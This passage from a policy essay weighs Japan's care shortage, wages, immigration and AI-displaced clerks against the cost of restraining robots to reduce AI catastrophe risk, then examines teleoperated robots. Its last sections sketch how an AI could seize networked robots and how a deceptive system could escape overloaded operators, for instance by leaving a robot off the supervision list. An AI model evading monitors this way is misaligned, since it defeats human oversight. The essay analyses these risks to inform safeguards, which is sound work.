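There is little research on what would attract people to care work. Maeura's 2023 review for the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training found that pay doesn't always motivate care workers, and that nobody had tested whether the government's pay schemes improved retention. *Aging and Wages of Long-term Care Workers*, which covers Japan from 2002 to 2017, found that most care workers who change jobs stay in health and welfare, while the rest go mainly to retail, manufacturing, and hotels and restaurants.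 The study concludes that pay must rise to bring in men as older women retire.

Germany has tried much larger raises. Between 2012 and 2024, pay after inflation rose by 35% for skilled elder-care workers and 42% for helpers, compared with 7% for all full-time employees (Carstensen, Seibert and Wiethölter, *Entgelte von Pflegekräften 2024*, 2025). A special minimum wage contributed, and since 2022 care insurers have paid only providers whose wages match collective agreements.

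The number of nurses and care workers in Germany, including those in hospitals, grew by 22% in the ten years to 2025, while total employment grew by 13%. A record 59,000 people began training as nurses in 2024/25. But Germany is still short of qualified staff. Beckmann and Suttner (2026), in *Arbeitsmarktsituation in Pflegeberufen*, report that foreigners account for all the growth in nursing and care jobs since 2022. The number of German citizens in these jobs has been falling.

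Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) infer in *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* that economic incentives alone can't solve the shortage. That is a fair reading of the past decade, but more Germans might have left care work without the raises, and many left only because they reached retirement age. Raises also take time to work because new staff need training. Employers want a nursing or assistant qualification for 96% of vacancies, while more than half of unemployed care workers want jobs that require none.

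### The cost of closing Japan's gap with pay

Japan had 2.126 million care workers in fiscal 2024 and will need 2.72 million in 2040, or 28% more. The raise needed to attract them depends on the elasticity of labor supply, e, which is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1%. If e stays constant, pay must be multiplied by

(2.72 ÷ 2.126)^(1/e)

The cost also depends on how many of these people work full time. A recent government grant cost 80.6 billion yen and provided 54,000 yen per full-time-equivalent care worker, which implies about 1.5 million full-time equivalents. With the same mix of full-time and part-time staff, the 2040 workforce would be 1.9 million full-time equivalents. At today's pay plus employers' social contributions, they would cost about 8.3 trillion yen a year. The table shows what the raise would add.

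| Extra workers for each 1% of pay | Raise needed | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 1.1 trillion yen |
| 1% | 28% | 2.3 trillion yen |
| 0.5% | 64% | 5.3 trillion yen |

In the middle case, care workers would earn slightly more than the average employee does now. The raise would cost less than 0.4% of Japan's output, or about 22,000 yen a year for each adult. Hiring the additional workers at today's pay would cost another 1.8 trillion yen, which Japan would have to spend even if enough people took the jobs without a raise.

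Japan could afford even the most expensive case. But the table leaves out how other employers would respond. Supermarkets and factories that lost staff would raise pay, and care homes would then have to raise theirs again. This is more likely when the workforce is shrinking, and it makes the last row more plausible than it looks.

Most of the raise would be a transfer to care workers from taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums. The country would lose only what the additional care workers would otherwise have produced.

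### Four million surplus office workers

Some of those workers might otherwise produce very little, because AI may take over their office jobs. In May 2025 Japan's economy ministry projected a shortage of 2.81 million production workers and a surplus of 2.14 million office workers in 2040, according to Xinhua's *Japan projects shortage of 3.26m workers in AI, robotics by 2040* (2025). The ministry's 2026 revision lowered the projected shortage and doubled the projected surplus. The table gives the revised figures, in millions.

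| Type of work | Workers in 2022 | Jobs in 2040 | Workers available in 2040 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14.55 | 10.39 | 14.76 | +4.37 |
| Factory production | 8.35 | 7.31 | 5.25 | −2.06 |
| Other hands-on work, such as building and services | 28.03 | 25.52 | 24.98 | −0.54 |
| Professional and technical | 12.88 | 18.67 | 16.86 | −1.81 |

The surplus and the shortages almost cancel out. The ministry estimated how many workers would be available for each type of job by extending past trends in the jobs people take. In *Theoretical Model and Data for Projections of Japan’s Industrial Structure in 2040*, Fukao, Arai and colleagues let wages and prices adjust in the model behind the industry totals, but the ministry's split of workers by occupation has no such adjustment, so young people keep heading for office work at the old rate even as office jobs disappear. The 2.06 million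 is therefore the number of people who would have to choose factory work instead of something else, and some of them would if factories paid more.

Many of the changes could happen without any clerk switching jobs. If office careers last 40 years and clerks' ages are evenly spread, 45% of the clerks of 2022 would have retired by 2040, leaving 8 million for 10.4 million jobs. Employers would still need some new clerks, but the rest of the adjustment would come from school leavers and graduates going into other work, and it is easier to interest a 20-year-old in a well-paid factory job than a 50-year-old clerk.

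There may not be that much time. If AI advances faster than in the main projection, the ministry thinks office jobs could fall to 6.8 million, which would make the surplus nearly 8 million. AI software has improved so quickly that this faster case now looks at least as likely as the main projection. About 1.2 million of today's clerks would then have to find other work even if no young people became clerks, and more would if the cuts came early.

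It is uncertain whether surplus office workers would take physical jobs, because there is little direct evidence on where they go when AI replaces them. Care competes for staff mainly with shops, factories and restaurants, which gives little reason to expect many office workers to move into it. A clerk on the average wage would also take a 21% pay cut to enter care. But the care gap would close if only about one in seven of the 4.37 million surplus office workers made the move, and a clerk who has lost her job would compare care pay with what she could still earn elsewhere, rather than with her old wage.

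Location is also an obstacle for some jobs. The ministry expects greater Tokyo to have 1.93 million more workers than jobs, while Hokkaido will be short 410,000 workers and Tohoku, in the northeast, 530,000. An unemployed clerk in Tokyo is unlikely to move to a farm in Hokkaido. Care jobs are easier for city workers to reach. The health ministry's labor white paper found that care employers in big cities feel the shortage more than those elsewhere, probably because better-paid industries compete for the same people. The population aged 75 or over will also grow faster near Tokyo, by 27% in Kanagawa between 2020 and 2040, compared with 6% in rural Kochi.

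### Workers from abroad

Japan had about 2.3 million foreign workers in October 2024 and a new record number a year later, with manufacturing employing the most, according to the Japan Economic Foundation. The government plans to admit up to about 1.23 million people by fiscal 2028 under two programs for less-skilled workers. Only about 90,000 foreigners work in elder care, according to Unseen Japan's *Why Foreign Workers Have Become Essential to Japan’s Elderly Care System*. They make up about 4% of the care workforce, while foreigners make up 20% of nurses and care workers in Germany.

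If foreigners made up 20% of Japan's care workforce in 2040, there would be about 544,000 of them, and the extra 454,000 would fill three-quarters of the gap. Japan would have to add about 30,000 a year, slightly more than the 26,000 a year that Germany added over the past decade. Germany had an advantage that Japan lacks, because nearly 100,000 of its foreign nurses and care workers are EU citizens, who need no work permit.

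Japan's earlier rules kept the number of foreign care workers low. From 2008, trade agreements let in care workers from Indonesia, the Philippines and later Vietnam, but they had to pass a national exam in Japanese within about four years. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) considers that requirement a main reason so few came. Only about 2,670 remain in the program. A visa introduced in 2019 has worked much better, with 54,916 care workers holding it by June 2025. Despite the pandemic, that is fairly close to the 60,000 the government had hoped for within five years.

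Foreign workers don't always stay where employers need them most. The 2019 visa allows workers to change jobs, and many move from the countryside to Tokyo and other cities. One operator in Okinawa lost four of the five workers it had trained. But a cooperative in rural Yamanashi, which helps with housing and explains country life to recruits before they arrive, keeps around 70% of them.

Japan also competes with Taiwan and Hong Kong, which many candidates prefer. The research arm of Japan's state aid agency, the Japan International Cooperation Agency, expects 5.91 million foreign workers in Japan in 2040 (The Japan Times, 2024). That is almost a million fewer than Japan would need to reach its growth target. The estimated gap more than doubled after the researchers allowed for slower growth in countries such as Vietnam and Myanmar, presumably because fewer people there will be able to afford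 to leave.

South Korea has been more hesitant to admit foreign care workers. It had about a million foreign workers in 2024, but its main visa for less-skilled workers serves mostly factories and farms. The government cut that visa's yearly quota from 165,000 in 2024 to 130,000 in 2025. A care visa for foreign graduates of Korean universities began with at most 400 places a year. The country forecasts a shortage of 110,000 care workers by 2028, so filling it through this visa would require far more places.

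Immigration does some harm to the countries that migrants leave. The number of skilled nurses in Germany from the Philippines, Tunisia, Indonesia and India rose from 2,000 in 2015 to 43,000 in 2025, partly through a state recruitment program. The nurses' families receive money from Germany, but a hospital in Tunis that loses a nurse gets none of it, even if Tunisian taxpayers funded her training. The harm is smaller when the destination country recruits people who would otherwise be unemployed and trains them itself. Japan's newer visas, which don't require a nursing degree, may do less damage for that reason.

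### Which shortages would last?

Until about 2030, Japan could ease its care shortage mainly by paying care workers more, with or without a restraint law. Easing the shortage will get harder in the 2030s, as the workforce shrinks while the number of old people keeps growing until 2042.

The economy ministry projects the largest shortages outside care. By 2040, factories would lack 2.56 million hands-on workers, farming, forestry and fishing 1.1 million, and construction 310,000. Factories can buy more fixed robots or move abroad, and larger farms can take over good land. Transport would have a surplus of 260,000 hands-on workers, although Recruit Works Institute expects Japan to lack 24% of the drivers it needs. The two forecasts conflict on whether transport will have a shortage at all, so neither is a sound basis for estimating the losses from restraining robots.

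Shortages in remote areas are likely to last longest. A village with few customers can't support a shop or a home-help agency at any reasonable wage, and most of the surplus clerks live near Tokyo. The economy ministry has estimated that Japan's output in fiscal 2040 could be 76 trillion yen lower if such places lack essential services, according to Jiji Press's *Service Shortages to Dent Japan FY ’40 GDP by 76 T. Yen* (2025). Robots might keep some of these services going, but like human workers, they would stand idle for much of the day in a village.

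For care, these alternatives put a rough ceiling on the cost of restraint. Suppose a robot could do a full-time care job for 3 million yen a year, as in the earlier tax example. Without it, Japan would have to attract a worker who would otherwise produce about 5.5 million yen a year, the cost of employing someone at the average wage, so it would lose 2.5 million yen a year for each full-time job. Robots might fill 40,000 to 544,000 care posts in 2040. Because many of these are part-time, the total loss would be 0.07 trillion to 0.9 trillion yen a year. It would be smaller if the workers were displaced clerks or came from abroad, and larger if the government held care fees down and people went without care.

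Higher wages can't do the same for the whole economy, because they add few workers to the total. The earlier estimate that robots could raise output by 4.8% was based on robots doing the work of 5 million people. To match that with immigration, Japan would need about 5 million foreign workers on top of the 5.91 million it already expects. Displaced office workers are a larger potential source of labor, and AI software would keep displacing them under a law that restrained only robots. Restraint would cost least if AI replaced office workers quickly and they were willing to do physical work, and most if they stayed unemployed while factories and care homes lacked workers.

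## How much risk must restraint remove to repay its cost?

Restraint works like insurance. People consume a little less for some years, and in return they become a little less likely to die in an AI catastrophe. For someone now alive, it is worth the price if

cut in risk × remaining years × value of a year > consumption lost

The value of a year of life and the loss are both measured in years of ordinary consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million value that Americans place on the life of a 40-year-old. Over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, about six times what an average American consumes annually. A year of life can be worth more than a year of consumption because people value the last dollars they spend much less than the first.

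If restraint costs 1% of consumption for 10 years, the total is 0.1 years of consumption. A 50-year-old in Japan has about 35 years left, worth 210 years of consumption if each year of life is valued at six years of consumption. Restraint then breaks even if it cuts the risk of death by 0.1 ÷ 210, or about 0.05 percentage points (one chance in 2,100). Someone in their late seventies has 12 years left, worth 72 years of consumption, so restraint would have to cut the risk by about 0.14 percentage points.

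The table repeats the calculation for the 50-year-old, using the earlier estimates of what robots might add to Japan's output. It treats lost output as lost consumption and leaves out what the robots cost, so the lower three rows overstate the loss.

| What restraint does | Years of consumption lost | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1% a year for ten years | 0.10 | 0.05 |
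| Delays robots worth 4.8% of output by ten years | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Bans those robots permanently | 1.68 | 0.80 |
| Delays robots worth 27% of output by ten years | 2.70 | 1.3 |

With a permanent ban, the break-even reduction in risk is 4.8% ÷ 6, or 0.8 percentage points, at every age. An old person has fewer years to lose in a catastrophe but also fewer years to live without the robots.

The test gives no weight to people not yet born. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley defend that choice for government policy. They argue that counting all future generations would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people today to reduce the risk, so a democracy can't adopt that approach as a guide. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

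### Acting alone, missing care and wasted effort

A country that acts alone in restraining robots bears the full cost of its own limit but gets only part of the safety that a worldwide limit would bring. If Japan's limit reduced the risk by a twentieth as much as a worldwide limit would, the worldwide limit would have to cut the risk by about 1 percentage point for Japan's limit to be worth its cost. That threshold counts only Japanese lives, although most of the benefit would go to people abroad. Japan produces around 4% of the world's output, so if everyone's lives counted, its limit would be a fair bargain at a twentieth of the worldwide reduction in risk.

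Lost consumption also leaves out the harm to people who go without care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-year limit causes 10,000 extra deaths a year in Japan among old people who would each have lived another five years. Over the decade, that is 500,000 years of life, worth 3 million years of consumption, or 0.024 years for each of Japan's 123 million people. Suppose also that half a million people lack proper care throughout the decade, which makes each of those years a fifth worse. This adds 0.049 years per person. Together, these harms raise the total loss from 0.1 years of consumption per person to 0.173, and the break-even from 0.05 points to 0.08. If higher pay could attract the missing workers, the increase would be much smaller.

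Restraint may also change nothing, because a takeover could come before robots matter or AI could become independent of people in some other way. If the chance of this is 80%, then to repay its cost, restraint must reduce risk five times as much in the other 20% of cases as it would have to if it always worked.

The effects of these difficulties multiply. Given the care losses and the 80% chance of failure, a worldwide limit that worked would have to remove about 0.4 points of risk, which is still modest. A successful limit in Japan alone would have to remove about 8 points. On these assumptions, nobody who puts the total risk below 8 points could support the Japanese limit. The threshold would be higher if restraint might backfire, for instance by causing a late rush to build robots, or if the catastrophe would kill only some people. If it killed half of all people, every break-even figure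 here would double.

### Growth against extinction

Jones's paper covers AI as a whole. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as the extra growth is larger than the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. With that value at 6, they should start using AI if the risk is 1% a year, because 6 × 1% is less than 10%, but shouldn't use it at all if the risk is 2%, because 6 × 2% is more than 10%.

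How long people should continue depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. If it falls slowly, as in what economists call log utility, they should continue for 40 years. They would then have taken a one-in-three risk of extinction and, if they survived, would be 55 times as rich. If the value falls faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

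In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if the alternative is a world without AI where consumption grows by 2% a year.

| How fast extra consumption loses its appeal | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
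| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones considers the slow case unappealing, and economists more often use the other two. In those, people who are already fairly well off gain little from more consumption, however much they get. Longer lives are different, because cancer and catastrophe are both ways of dying, and a lower chance of dying from one can offset a higher chance of dying from the other.

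For robots alone, the middle and bottom rows of the first column are the best guide. Robots that assemble motors make people richer but don't cure cancer, and while robots that provide care might save some lives, nothing suggests that they would halve the death rate. Even the growth assumed in the first column is far higher than Japan's planned robots would bring. If those robots added a third of a percentage point to growth each year, as in the earlier worked example, restraint would be the better choice once they added more than about 0.06 percentage points of extinction risk a year (0.33 ÷ 6).

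Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* and showed that the case for accepting a high risk weakens if the economy can grow without advanced AI. This reasoning applies more strongly to robots, because AI software would keep raising output under a law that limited only robots.

### What safety is worth buying

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a country should spend on reducing that risk if it develops AI anyway. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the average American produces in a year.

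His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the decade. The average across 10 million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1%. In a third of the simulations, the best amount is zero because the risk is small or the spending does little to reduce it.

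Spending 15.8% fails the simple break-even test. Ten years of it would cost the average American about $134,000 and remove a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare a decade of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and the risk would have to be 10% to justify spending 15.8%. Some experts think the risk is that high. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

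His general reasoning applies to robots, but his estimate of effectiveness does not. He had to guess how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes, and nobody has measured how much a limit on robots would remove either. Restraint also has to be compared with other ways of reducing risk. If a country could remove more risk by spending 1% of its consumption on safety research than by forgoing robots worth 1%, it should choose the research, even if the benefits of restraint would also exceed its cost.

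Jones also considers people who care about the next generation. If they include one future generation the same size as today's, and value each newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, the amount at stake triples. The risk reduction needed in the first example would then fall from 0.05 points to less than 0.02.

### The lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the deaths that waiting might allow, a loss that could be far greater than lost consumption. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without the operation.

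In his simplest model, superintelligence raises people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 if it doesn't kill everyone, because it cuts their yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

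Delaying the launch of AI may be better than launching it now or never, since researchers can use the time to make it safer. But someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, so another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by a similar amount. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If the risk halves each year, the best delay is about two and a half years. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace.

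Bostrom cautions that his models don't amount to a policy. He leaves out future generations. Häggström objects to that omission in *Full speed ahead!*, and he also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, but Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

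Most of the lives in Bostrom's calculation would not depend on robots. Under a robot limit, AI could still design drugs, and people could carry out the experiments. The limit might cause some delay because, as Forethought notes, certain kinds of research may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments. If restraint delayed the end of death from disease and aging by one month, up to 5 million more people would die, or 0.06% of the world's population. To offset those deaths, restraint would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.05 points needed to offset the lost consumption in the first example.

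Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The old would have similar reasons to oppose a temporary limit on robots. In the first example, the 78-year-old needs a cut in risk nearly three times as large as the 50-year-old needs, and she is also more likely to need care.

### Pausing electricity

Opponents of an AI pause sometimes compare it to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was then one technology among many, but so many later inventions depended on it that a pause would have held back most other progress. These opponents argue that if AI comes to drive nearly all economic growth, stopping AI will stop growth.

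This is a fair point about the cost, but electricity never threatened to kill everyone. The cost also has an upper limit in Jones's model. In the two cases where extra consumption loses value fastest as people get richer, even unlimited wealth isn't worth a chance of extinction above 7.1% or 2.6%. People in poor countries might reasonably accept a higher risk, since extra consumption would improve their lives more.

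A limit on general-purpose robots would leave other machines and AI software alone, so it would be more like holding back one kind of motor than holding back all electricity. The comparison with all electricity would become more accurate if robots could do most physical work, because a country without them would then miss much of the growth that AI made possible elsewhere.

Governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades, although some people doubt this. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Restraint can last even when many people die as a result. In one of Grace's examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year.

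### While robots are clumsy

A country loses little by restraining robots that can't do much, but it gains little safety either, since such robots couldn't keep AI running without people. Cotra and Lee, who disagree about almost everything else, both think today's humanoids have little practical use. As robots improve, a country loses more by restraining them but also gains more protection.

The table uses the same 50-year-old to show the cost of limiting robots for one year. The losses in the first two rows are illustrative, and the third assumes that each of Japan's 10 million robots does the work of three people.

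| What robots can do | Consumption lost in a year | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry boxes and fill shelves | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| Lift people and assemble small batches | 2.4% | 0.011 |
| Do most physical jobs day and night | 27% | 0.13 |

Restraining robots would probably mean losing their benefits well before it provided protection, because robots are likely to be useful in care homes long before they can keep a chip factory running. Restraint would start to look more worthwhile only when robots came close to replacing the last people AI depends on.

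That seems to favor waiting, and Bostrom makes a similar case for AI itself. He thinks a pause would improve safety most just after superintelligence becomes possible but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another.

But acting early has advantages too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models when an AI laboratory should pause. In the model, early safety research protects every later system, while a late pause can't undo risks people have already faced. In one scenario, where a laboratory does safety research before resuming development, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a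 forecasting group, and on a guess about how productive safety research is.

A limit on robots alone couldn't achieve a reduction like that, because the laboratory would keep training stronger systems. But the problem of acting too late also applies to robots. A limit on new robots can't remove the millions already built, and care homes and factories may depend on robots by the time robots can repair chip-making machines.

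Lawmakers could try to avoid giving up the benefits of robots too early by passing a limit now that takes effect only when robots reach a certain level of ability. Until then, the law would cost the economy almost nothing. But the test would have to detect a dangerous ability before robots with the necessary hardware became widespread, since a software update could give all of them that ability at once. A cautious government would therefore set the threshold low, perhaps at about the point where robots can first lift and wash people.

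## Could remotely operated robots do the work while people stay in control?

A person controls a teleoperated robot from a distance, all or part of the time. If the law required a human operator, shops and care homes could still use robots, and AI would still need people to get physical work done. This compromise works only if operators do much of the controlling themselves and AI cannot easily replace them.

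### How a person controls a distant robot

RHP Friends is a 54-kilogram humanoid that Kawasaki Heavy Industries developed with Japanese and French researchers. Benallegue, Lorthioir and colleagues (2024) explain in *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* that its operator wears a headset showing the view from two cameras in the robot's head. Trackers on the operator's elbows and lower back, and a controller in each hand, capture movements that the robot's arms copy. The operator steers the robot's steps with joysticks. When a gripper touches something, force sensors in the robot's wrist make the matching controller vibrate. The robot's own software keeps it balanced. With an earlier version, the team found that people can learn the basics within an hour.

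Some operators control a robot by moving the joints of a mechanical copy by hand, and the robot's joints follow. This suits a robot whose arm has few joints, because software doesn't have to work out which joint angles would put the gripper where the operator wants it.

Camera images take time to reach a remote operator, and commands take time to get back to the robot. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) collected figures from American driverless-car companies that use remote staff to assist their cars. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad, including some in the Philippines. At 250 milliseconds each way, an operator whose robot fumbles a bottle sees it slip a quarter of a second late, and the correction takes another quarter of a second to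 reach the robot.

If the connection fails when a robot has half lifted someone out of bed, it can't safely stop and wait as a shop robot can, or pull over as a car usually can. It would need software that could at least lower the person on its own.

A remote operator may only advise a machine rather than steer it. Waymo's remote staff advise its cars about confusing scenes but leave the driving to the software, while Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar range for humanoids, from direct teleoperation to high-level supervision.

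### One operator, one robot

Teleoperation saves no labor if each robot needs its own operator, and it may use more because the robots are slow. DroneXL (2025) reported that in tests, NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, took five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher. If a person could do the same job by hand in one minute, using the robot would take five times as much labor.

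Remote operation can be worthwhile even when it doesn't reduce the number of workers needed, because it can keep them out of danger. Japanese contractors have used remotely driven excavators since the 1990s, when they cleared debris below the Mount Unzen volcano. Each machine needed an operator, but the operators could work away from the path of mudslides.

OriHime robots let people do jobs they otherwise couldn't. Their maker, Ory Laboratory, runs a café in Tokyo where people with severe disabilities greet customers and take orders through the robots from home or a hospital bed. In a 2018 trial, the operators earned 1,000 yen an hour, a normal part-time wage. The small OriHime can talk and gesture but can't carry anything, so a taller model brings the drinks. An operator may do no more work in an hour than a waiter would, but the whole hour adds to the country's labor supply. Benallegue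 and colleagues hope that remote work could bring people into care in the same way.

### One operator, many robots

Like apple-picking robots, remotely operated robots save labor by letting one person look after several machines. With ten robots per operator, software must do at least 90% of the work. In practice it must do more, because robots sometimes need help at the same moment. If each robot needs help 10% of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. If each needs help 5% of the time, that falls to about 9%.

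How much a wait for a remote operator matters depends on the job. A robot can wait ten minutes for help with a can that has tipped over, but a care home resident shouldn't be left on the toilet that long. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated vehicles at road works, found that how long a vehicle could wait limited the number of simultaneous requests more than the operators' abilities did, though its operators were alert and rested.

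The table compares ratios from *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025), *HELP* (2026), Waymo and Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*.

| Work | Machines per person | What the people do |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | Commonly half or fewer | Control the robot together |
| Robots still in training | 6 | One takes over remotely and one resets robots on site |
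| Driverless taxis | About 43 | Advise the cars |
| Refilling drinks shelves | Up to 50 | Recover dropped or fallen drinks |

The taxi ratio is Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars divided by the roughly 70 staff on duty in February 2026. Some cars are always parked, so the true ratio is lower. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

### Tokyo's shelves and Manila's operators

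The best-documented case in Japan is Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robots refill drinks shelves in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores. The robots do only this job, so a law on general-purpose robots would probably not cover them, but they show how remote work might develop.

In January 2024 the company's chief executive, Jin Tomioka, gave its success rates in The Worldfolio's *Telexistence* (2024). Out of every 1,000 drinks, the software shelved 960 by itself, operators in Manila handled 29, and 11 attempts failed. The shop's staff presumably had to pick up those drinks.

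About 60 people in Manila monitored the robots around the clock, according to a Rest of World article that Human Progress quotes. If they were the whole staff and each worked 40 hours a week, an average of about 14 would have been on duty, one for every 21 stores. The ratio of 50 would then be a peak rather than an average.

The remote operators' work would add up to 1.1 hours per store per day. A shop assistant who shelved 1,000 drinks at ten seconds each would need 2.8 hours. Both of those figures are guesses, but if they are right, the robots would save about 60% of the labor. That is much less than one might expect from the 96% automation rate, because operators spend time watching for failures even when nothing fails.

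The saving is larger for Japan, because an hour worked in Manila doesn't add to the labor shortage in Tokyo. The labor is also cheap. Operators earn $250 to $315 a month, about the same as call-center agents, according to Outsource Accelerator. When Telexistence advertised for robot pilots in Japan in 2022, pay started at 1,450 yen an hour (SoraNews24, 2022), or about five times as much for a full month. Tomioka said he chose the Philippines for its wages and young population. The operators risk nausea from the headsets and may lose their jobs as the robots improve.

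Remote work could also turn night shifts into day shifts. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government suggested in 2019 that operators in several time zones could keep shops open around the clock. Manila is only an hour behind Tokyo, so operators there still work nights. Someone in Peru could do the same shift by day, but with a longer signal delay.

### Homes and care

1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025 at $20,000. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said at the time that teleoperators would do much of the work at first. A year later, an operator wearing a headset still controlled NEO, according to the Russian magazine Computerra (2026). The Robot Report explained that owners can book an operator for chores the robot hasn't learned.

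Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the first buyers must agree to let employees see inside their homes through the robot's cameras. Owners can choose when an operator connects, mark rooms as off limits, and have faces blurred. These terms are poorly suited to care. Blurring a resident's face gives her little privacy while a stranger in another country washes her, and a resident with dementia may be unable to agree to the terms.

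The robot RHP Friends divides the work between software and a human operator in another way. At a Tokyo robot exhibition in 2023, software controlled the robot as it pushed a lifting device up to a bed and used it to move a person into a wheelchair. The device, Hug, is the kind that most staff in Wright's nursing home abandoned. An operator took over only to reset a circuit breaker, a task nobody had programmed. Because the team worried about reliability, it showed the remote part on only two of the four days, with the breaker box lowered to a convenient height. The demonstration was rehearsed, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would cope with a frightened resident.

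Benallegue and colleagues expect remote help to be most useful late at night, when few staff are around. If each of 100 homes needed 20 minutes of help in an eight-hour night, about four operators would be busy on average, and eight might be enough to cover the busiest moments. Sharing operators would save far less in the morning rush.

### Operators train their replacements

While an operator works, the robot can record its camera footage and what the operator makes it do. AI developers use such recordings to train models to do the same job without an operator.

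In the largest Japanese example, the AI Robot Association collected over 80,000 hours of recordings with 56 Toyota robots at eight sites (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, *AIRoA MoMa*, 2026). Operators worked through tasks in fixed steps, such as moving to a shelf and then grasping a bottle, and the system recorded whether each step succeeded. The team then used 15,952 of those hours to further train an existing model from the American company Physical Intelligence.

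After more training for particular tasks, the robot completed 60 of 70 attempts (85.7%) at single steps without an operator. At that rate, it would complete a job with four such steps and no second tries only about 54% of the time. That isn't good enough for a shop, but the 80,000 hours of recordings took only about 40 person-years to make. 100,000 teleoperated robots working in Japan could record another 80,000 hours in 48 minutes.

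Restraint might prolong the shortage of robot data, but widespread teleoperation would end it faster than almost anything else. Telexistence's operators produce especially useful data because they handle the cases the software gets wrong. Telexistence announced that it and Physical Intelligence plan to use the recordings to train robots to handle those cases fully autonomously. It also sells recordings to other robot makers, priced by length and task difficulty (Telexistence (2025)). It has an agreement with Seven-Eleven Japan to gather data for humanoids from the chain's more than 20,000 stores.

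### Switching from a person to AI

A teleoperated robot receives commands over a network, and a computer program can send the same commands. The association's models work this way, learning to produce the movements that operators made. RHP Friends already switches between its software and an operator in the middle of a task.

If Japan already had 10 million remotely operated robots, an AI system that could control them wouldn't have to spend years building its own robots, because it would only need to get into the network. Robots will need human operators until AI can control them on its own, whether or not a law requires operators. Such a law would matter only after that, when a software change could get around it.

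The requirement still has some value. Companies that obeyed it would have people who could see what the robots were doing, and an AI system would have to take over the link undetected. An operator steering one robot would probably notice if it started to assemble something strange. But with 50 robots for each operator, 10 million robots would need only 200,000 operators on duty, and each would see very little of what any one robot did.

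If each of the 50 robots acted once every ten seconds, an operator who approved every action would have to approve five a second. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* reports that supervising more robots raises workload and can reduce people's awareness of what is happening, while more automation may make them complacent. Switching between tasks also increases errors and delays, according to research cited in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). In some systems, software also chooses which robots a person should look at. This saves attention when the robots are merely clumsy, but a deceptive system could hide a robot's behavior by leaving that robot off the list.

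Driverless cars show that it can be unclear whether people or software are in control. The companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. People don't have the final say if software can overrule them, but software that can't do so will act on the mistakes of someone who may have looked at the scene for only a few seconds.

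### Safeguards and what they cost

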